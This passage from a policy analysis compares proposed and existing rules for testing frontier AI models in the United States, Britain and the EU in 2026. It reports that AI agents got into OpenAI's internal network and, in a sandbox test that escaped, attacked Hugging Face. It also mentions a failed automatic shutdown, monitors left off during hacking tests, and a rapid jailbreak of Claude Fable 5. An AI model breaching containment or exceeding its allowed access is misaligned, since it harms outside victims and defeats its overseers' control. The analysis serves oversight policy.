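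Hashim and colleagues call the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the original version in July. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would let a new Commerce Department official license independent organisations to assess AI companies, and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The July text, *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), defines an assessment as a review of whether a developer's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring are adequate.

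This kind of assessment covers the company, while Gottheimer's review covers each model. Assessors reviewing the company might have noticed that OpenAI wasn't running its monitors during hacking tests, but they could easily miss an unusually dangerous model from a well-run developer. The two kinds of review would work well together.

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan has since been revising her bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. The new version would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors.

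The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require companies to be able to shut down their most advanced models and to report serious incidents, but it would not require a test before release. The Office of Ted Lieu's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action bipartisan House bill* describes fines of up to $20 million a day for companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. At the maximum rate, a company at that threshold would owe a year's AI revenue after 25 days. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed on 20 September, when a working one would have been useful.

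Any of these bills would be hard to enact. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. But Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and WLRN quotes him dismissing the industry's calls for regulation. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, who hosts a podcast that favours action on AI risk, notes that a bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster and 67 to override a veto. If every Democrat voted for it, supporters would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster and 11 to override a veto. An override would also take 290 House votes, including about 31 from Republicans.

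Wiblin thinks 60 Senate votes are probably achievable, but that overriding a veto would be very difficult without weakening the rules. Narrower measures, such as incident reporting and kill switches, may have a better chance. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring also sees openings for bipartisan legislation, but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing uncertain. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so Gottheimer will have to reintroduce his in January if it hasn't passed by then.

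### What the states require

States have mostly tried to make developers disclose and check their own safety work. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on published safety plans and incident reports rather than tests by state officials. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 concern outside organisations that verify or audit AI systems, and Illinois' SB 315 covers audits and safety reporting.

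The main federal threat to such laws in 2026 was the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Trahan and Obernolte published two days after Trump's order. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the bill would override, for three years, state rules on how developers train and evaluate frontier models and what conditions they must meet to release them. The law firm DLA Piper concludes in *US Federal* that the bill could displace three state laws on frontier developers.

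Developers would still have to publish a framework describing their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their security and their internal use of models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that these requirements closely track the state laws. The draft also calls for a report on each new model's risks, but lets the developer publish it on the day of release, in which case outsiders would learn about a problem at the same time as anyone who wanted to exploit it.

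Under the draft, states would mainly have lost the freedom to set stricter rules. Supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies down. That concern is reasonable for testing before release, because a model served over the internet reaches every state at once, and repeating the same test in each would waste time. It is a weaker objection to a state rule stricter than the federal minimum, particularly while no federal test is mandatory. The debate has moved in the states' favour since June. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws.

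### Should the government be able to stop a release?

Supporters of binding rules argue that a company can abandon a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. In its letter, ARI acknowledges that voluntary access is a step forward but complains that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Most leading developers have agreed to some federal testing, so the voluntary system works fairly well for companies that want to cooperate. It fails when testing matters most, which is when officials have found a serious problem and the developer is under pressure to launch.

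House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress can't rush AI legislation, and Trump has objected to anything that might slow the industry. Gottheimer answers that his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation". A 60-day review would still have a real downside. If hacking ability kept growing at the rate UK AISI estimated in February, the length of task that the best models can complete would rise by about a third in that time. But all American developers would face the same rule, and they could do much of their own testing and repairs during the review. The delay would matter more in competition with Chinese developers, who could release models abroad without waiting.

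The strongest practical objection is that the NSA might not have enough staff. If six developers each submitted five new or substantially modified models a year, and every review took the full 60 days, the agency would have about five reviews running at any time, and more when several companies launched together. Its experts would also have other work. If they couldn't keep up, the missed-deadline rule would turn some mandatory reviews into formalities.

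CAISI has more experience of this work but a weaker legal basis. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Congress has never formally authorised it, which makes it easier for an administration to shrink or abolish. The June draft would have formally authorised CAISI and funding of $100 million a year for three years. Congress should provide similar authority and funding whichever bill it prefers, since the voluntary system needs capable testers too.

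Secrecy is hard to avoid because a published hacking test could help attackers and let developers train their models on the answers. But a classified benchmark makes it hard for anyone outside government to tell whether the pass mark is sensible. The NSA also has a conflict of interest because it both breaks into foreign computer systems and helps protect American ones. A model that finds unknown flaws would be valuable to the NSA's own hackers, who might prefer that those flaws stay unrepaired. CAISI could reduce this problem by taking part in each review and publishing an unclassified summary.

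Officials could also use a power to stop releases for political ends, by holding up a company that criticised the president or going easy on one whose owner supported him. Lau and colleagues report that Trump has already intervened directly in the industry, lobbying Nvidia's board in November, which then reinstated the chief executive who had resigned 11 days earlier. Gottheimer's deadline limits delay, but it does less to stop officials from attaching unreasonable recommendations to a review they finish on time.

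Anthropic's draft bill sets much tighter limits on when the government could block a model. It could do so only if officials could foresee the model soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. Anthropic has an obvious interest in these limits, which would have made it much harder for the government to restrict Fable 5 as it did in June.

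A judge is a good protection against political misuse, but the damage threshold is probably too high. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the leading labs have disclosed caused that much harm. The Hugging Face attack was a serious crime, yet a model likely to repeat it might not meet the threshold. A better rule would let officials delay a release for a few weeks on weaker evidence if they gave written reasons tied to risks named in the law. Longer delays would require a judge's approval.

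## United Kingdom and European Union: powers to test and to stop a release

Britain spends about eight times as much a year on its government AI testers as the United States does, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But UK AISI has no legal right to see a model, so it can test one before release only if the developer agrees, and the developer is free to ignore the findings. British regulators also have no power to test AI systems before release or to block their release, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

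In 2024 Computer Weekly reported that MPs were concerned about claims that some developers had not given UK AISI their models before release, despite agreeing to do so at Bletchley Park. Access seems to have improved since then, but UK AISI still can't act on what it learns. Its testers had a working jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 within hours. They may not have wanted Anthropic to delay the launch, but they could not have required it to.

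### The Commons committee's proposal

On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed giving Britain powers to test AI models and stop their release. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework. It warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the government disagree about whether a model is safe.

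On 13 October, the committee heard evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from UK AISI and government officials, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). SCL, a British society for technology law, reports that the former employees described commercial pressure, as well as contracts and financial penalties that can discourage staff from raising concerns.

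The developers told MPs that they wouldn't release unsafe models. But each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its own model meets it, so they could all keep that promise and still release models that a competitor would have held back. People who resigned over safety are not representative of staff, but the committee's argument doesn't depend on their being typical, because even careful companies can disagree about how much risk other people should bear.

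Six of the ten gaps directly concern testing. The remedies in the table are the committee's, but the 2026 examples only illustrate where each might have mattered.

| Gap | What the committee wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | meaningful access for independent evaluators to designated high-risk systems | UK AISI needs the developer's permission to test |
| Independent verification | a regulator that can require outside checks of safety claims | OpenAI's claim of a hundredfold cut in attacks |
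| Containment and internal use | rules that apply during development, and a power to pause high-risk training and testing | the Hugging Face attack |
| Safety evidence before release | a mandatory assessment with independent scrutiny, repeated after material changes | DeepSeek's model, which an old public jailbreak unlocked |
| Incident reporting | mandatory reports of incidents and near misses | OpenAI's agents entering its internal network in June |
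| Power to stop | a power to delay or prohibit deployment and to suspend services | UK AISI's early jailbreak of Fable 5 |

Near-miss reporting could be especially useful. OpenAI's staff knew in June that agents were getting into its research network, but a rule that covered only harm to outsiders wouldn't have required a report until the attack on Hugging Face. The law would need a tight definition of "near miss", however. Anthropic's search for old breaches first flagged millions of transcripts, and a regulator that received a report on each would learn very little. Requiring a report only when an agent gets past a containment control would produce far fewer reports.

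Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, UK AISI would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also argues that UK AISI should not become a regulator, because this would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. Developers may well share more with testers who can't punish them. However, if the regulator used UK AISI's findings to stop releases, developers would probably treat UK AISI as part of the regulator anyway. A legal right of access would limit the damage, since developers could no longer refuse to cooperate.

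The plan's biggest weakness is the regulator's limited power over foreign developers. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies, which are outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models. A British regulator could stop a company from selling a model in Britain, and could probably supervise training and tests there, but it couldn't halt a training run in California. Suspending a model in Britain also wouldn't protect a British hospital from a criminal who used it abroad. The regulator's power over foreign developers would come mostly from their wish to keep British customers.

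### What the British government has said

The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so its formal response to *Guardrails for growth* is due in January 2027. So far, ministers' letters and speeches show that the government is more worried than it was in the spring but has not committed to binding tests.

In April, an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan, now minister for AI, replied that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By 23 September, Narayan (2026) had told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which leaves a law possible but does not promise one.

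Five days later, Narayan said that "testing is good but clearly insufficient" and that countries must harden their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). He is right that testing can't do everything. In November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. If they used a freely downloaded model from abroad, a British test before release would probably not have stopped them, but better defences might have. This is not a reason to keep testing voluntary. If the risks have grown, as Narayan says, it is more important that testers can get the models they need.

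Narayan promised greater safeguards in a speech on 12 October, but *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) questioned whether the pledges went far enough. A few days earlier, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. The government had also rejected an emergency "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

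Burnham gave the clearest statement so far on 30 November. He told a parliamentary committee that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails that he wants countries to agree on:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
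- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, says the prime minister adopted many of the principles in the report by Byrne's committee. That is fair for incident reporting and independent checks, but Burnham's guardrails include neither a right for UK AISI to demand a model nor a power to stop a release. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, so a developer could still decline. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI, which could help ministers settle their disagreements.

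### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union already has a binding law, the AI Act. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate others.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out the main duties. Developers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming. They must assess and reduce the risks, document serious incidents and report them to the authorities, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack. Releasing a model under an open licence doesn't exempt its developer. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with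 a transition period for models already on the market.

The Act doesn't specify how many hours of red-teaming are enough or what result a model must achieve. In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice, written by independent experts, to fill in some of the detail. Companies can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to writing a framework that sets out which risks they will accept. They also commit to giving the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report on each new model by the time they release it.

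The Code also goes further than the Act on outside testing. The Act's article on very capable models requires evaluation and adversarial testing but doesn't say that outsiders must do it, although Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, describes the use of external experts as an obligation under the Act. The Code makes independent external evaluation the normal practice, with exceptions, such as when the developer can't find qualified evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code. Meta refused when it first appeared, but still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

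The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, for instance, counted from when it learns of the breach. Anthropic discovered its January breach only in August, so a report five days later would have met such a deadline but reached the AI Office about seven months after the breach. The deadline therefore leads to prompt reports only if companies also monitor their models closely.

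### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines. These powers form a rough sequence. The AI Office can first demand documents from a developer and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

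The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover above €500 million, the maximum is therefore 3%, or about 11 days' revenue. A company that expected a long delay to cost more than that might accept the fine, so the power to restrict a model is the more important threat.

The AI Office first used its powers within a month, sending developers formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers the Commission didn't name and covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright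 and training data. Some press reports describe a safety review of more than 30 companies, probably confusing the two sets.

Virkkunen later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. She also warned that competition could lead companies to sell products they hadn't tested enough, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

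On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

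Virkkunen called information requests the first step and said formal investigations were possible. As far as is publicly known, by early December the Commission had not used these powers to evaluate or restrict a model or to fine a developer. Four months is a short time for a new regulator to build a case, but several new frontier models came out in that time, and the Commission's questions were still largely about events in the summer.

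### How the two systems compare

The British committee's proposal is stricter than the EU's law in some respects, while Britain's current arrangement is much weaker than both.

| | Britain now | Committee's proposal | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of access | none; developers agree to tests | legal powers to get access to models | the AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model |
| Who judges the evidence | the developer, with advice from UK AISI | the regulator, using limits set by ministers and evidence from UK AISI | the developer first; the AI Office can review its judgement |
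| Power to delay a release | none | the regulator can delay or prohibit it | no approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Models used only inside a company | no specific power | the regulator can pause high-risk training and testing | disputed |

UK AISI often gets deeper access by agreement, including to models without refusal training, than a reluctant company would give under a legal order. But another American order like the one that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 could cut off British testers even if the company wanted to help. A British law wouldn't fully solve this, because an American company would still have to obey its own government. The EU's AI Office has a stronger legal position but much less experience testing frontier models. The two bodies could share methods and, where the law allows, findings.

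In both the UK and the EU, the developer is the first to judge whether its model is safe. The committee would require independent scrutiny before a high-risk system goes into use. In the EU, the AI Office may begin a detailed review only after it receives the developer's report. That report can arrive on the day of release, so criminals may already be using the model when the review begins.

The Commission's power works best on a model already on sale. It could act before release, but it would need to know about the model and the risk in time, and the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer. The American AI Security Act would at least create a waiting period. The committee's plan would let the regulator delay a release, but Parliament would have to decide how long a review may take. Like the American bill, the plan would need an exemption for urgent safeguard repairs.

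**Internal models.** Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the summer's attacks. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials, so it is a poor fit for a sandbox test that reached the internet by accident. However, the Act requires developers to address systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as its use.

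The Hugging Face attack shows why this is awkward. A few of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, so its developer clearly had duties towards it. But nearly all the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. If the exclusion applies to that model, Europe's rules cover the few GPT-5.6 Sol agents more clearly than the ones that did most of the damage. The committee's proposal avoids this problem because its safeguards would apply during development, though only where Britain has jurisdiction.

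### Objections from industry and civil society

The British government argues that AI should be regulated at the point of use because a general-purpose model has many applications, most of them harmless. A hospital and a toy company can use the same model but need very different rules. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, replies that some dangers, such as help with hacking a bank or an escape from human control, come from the model itself, and that UK AISI can't compel a developer to reduce them. Ritchie's argument is more convincing for the failures of 2026. A hospital can't repair a classifier that a jailbreak defeats, and the victim of a containment failure may never have used the model.

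Expensive testing could also protect the richest companies from competition. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* raises this concern about OpenAI, which supports mandatory rules and independent assessment but can afford them more easily than a small rival. OpenAI responds that the rules should focus on the biggest companies. A threshold based on capability would be safer, since a small company can release a dangerous model too. Free government testing, which UK AISI already provides, would reduce small companies' costs without lowering the standard.

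The Trump administration opposes any new international rules. According to Stan, the White House has reportedly told G20 members to take a "hands off" approach, and Trump says that slowing American developers would give China an advantage. European rules partly address that concern because they also apply to Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, and Arab48 reports that the August requests went to some of them. But the rules are much harder to enforce against a developer that publishes an open-weight model and has no European business to lose. The British committee says ministers should pursue an international agreement but act at home without waiting for it.

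Some campaigners and politicians think testing powers are too modest. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, though such bills rarely become law without government support. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* reports a call for a more practical measure, a regulator that could compel access, set conditions for public release and intervene when it identifies harm.

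Supporters of a British AI law disagree about how much it should cover. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a broad bill with a single regulator, and its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) raises discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions made with AI. The Tony Blair Institute prefers a narrow bill on frontier safety that leaves technical details, such as thresholds and testing methods, for later rules. A narrow bill would probably be quicker to pass and easier to update as hacking tests go out of date. The human rights problems are just as real, but they involve many ordinary systems that will never need a test of their hacking ability, so Parliament could deal with them in a separate law.
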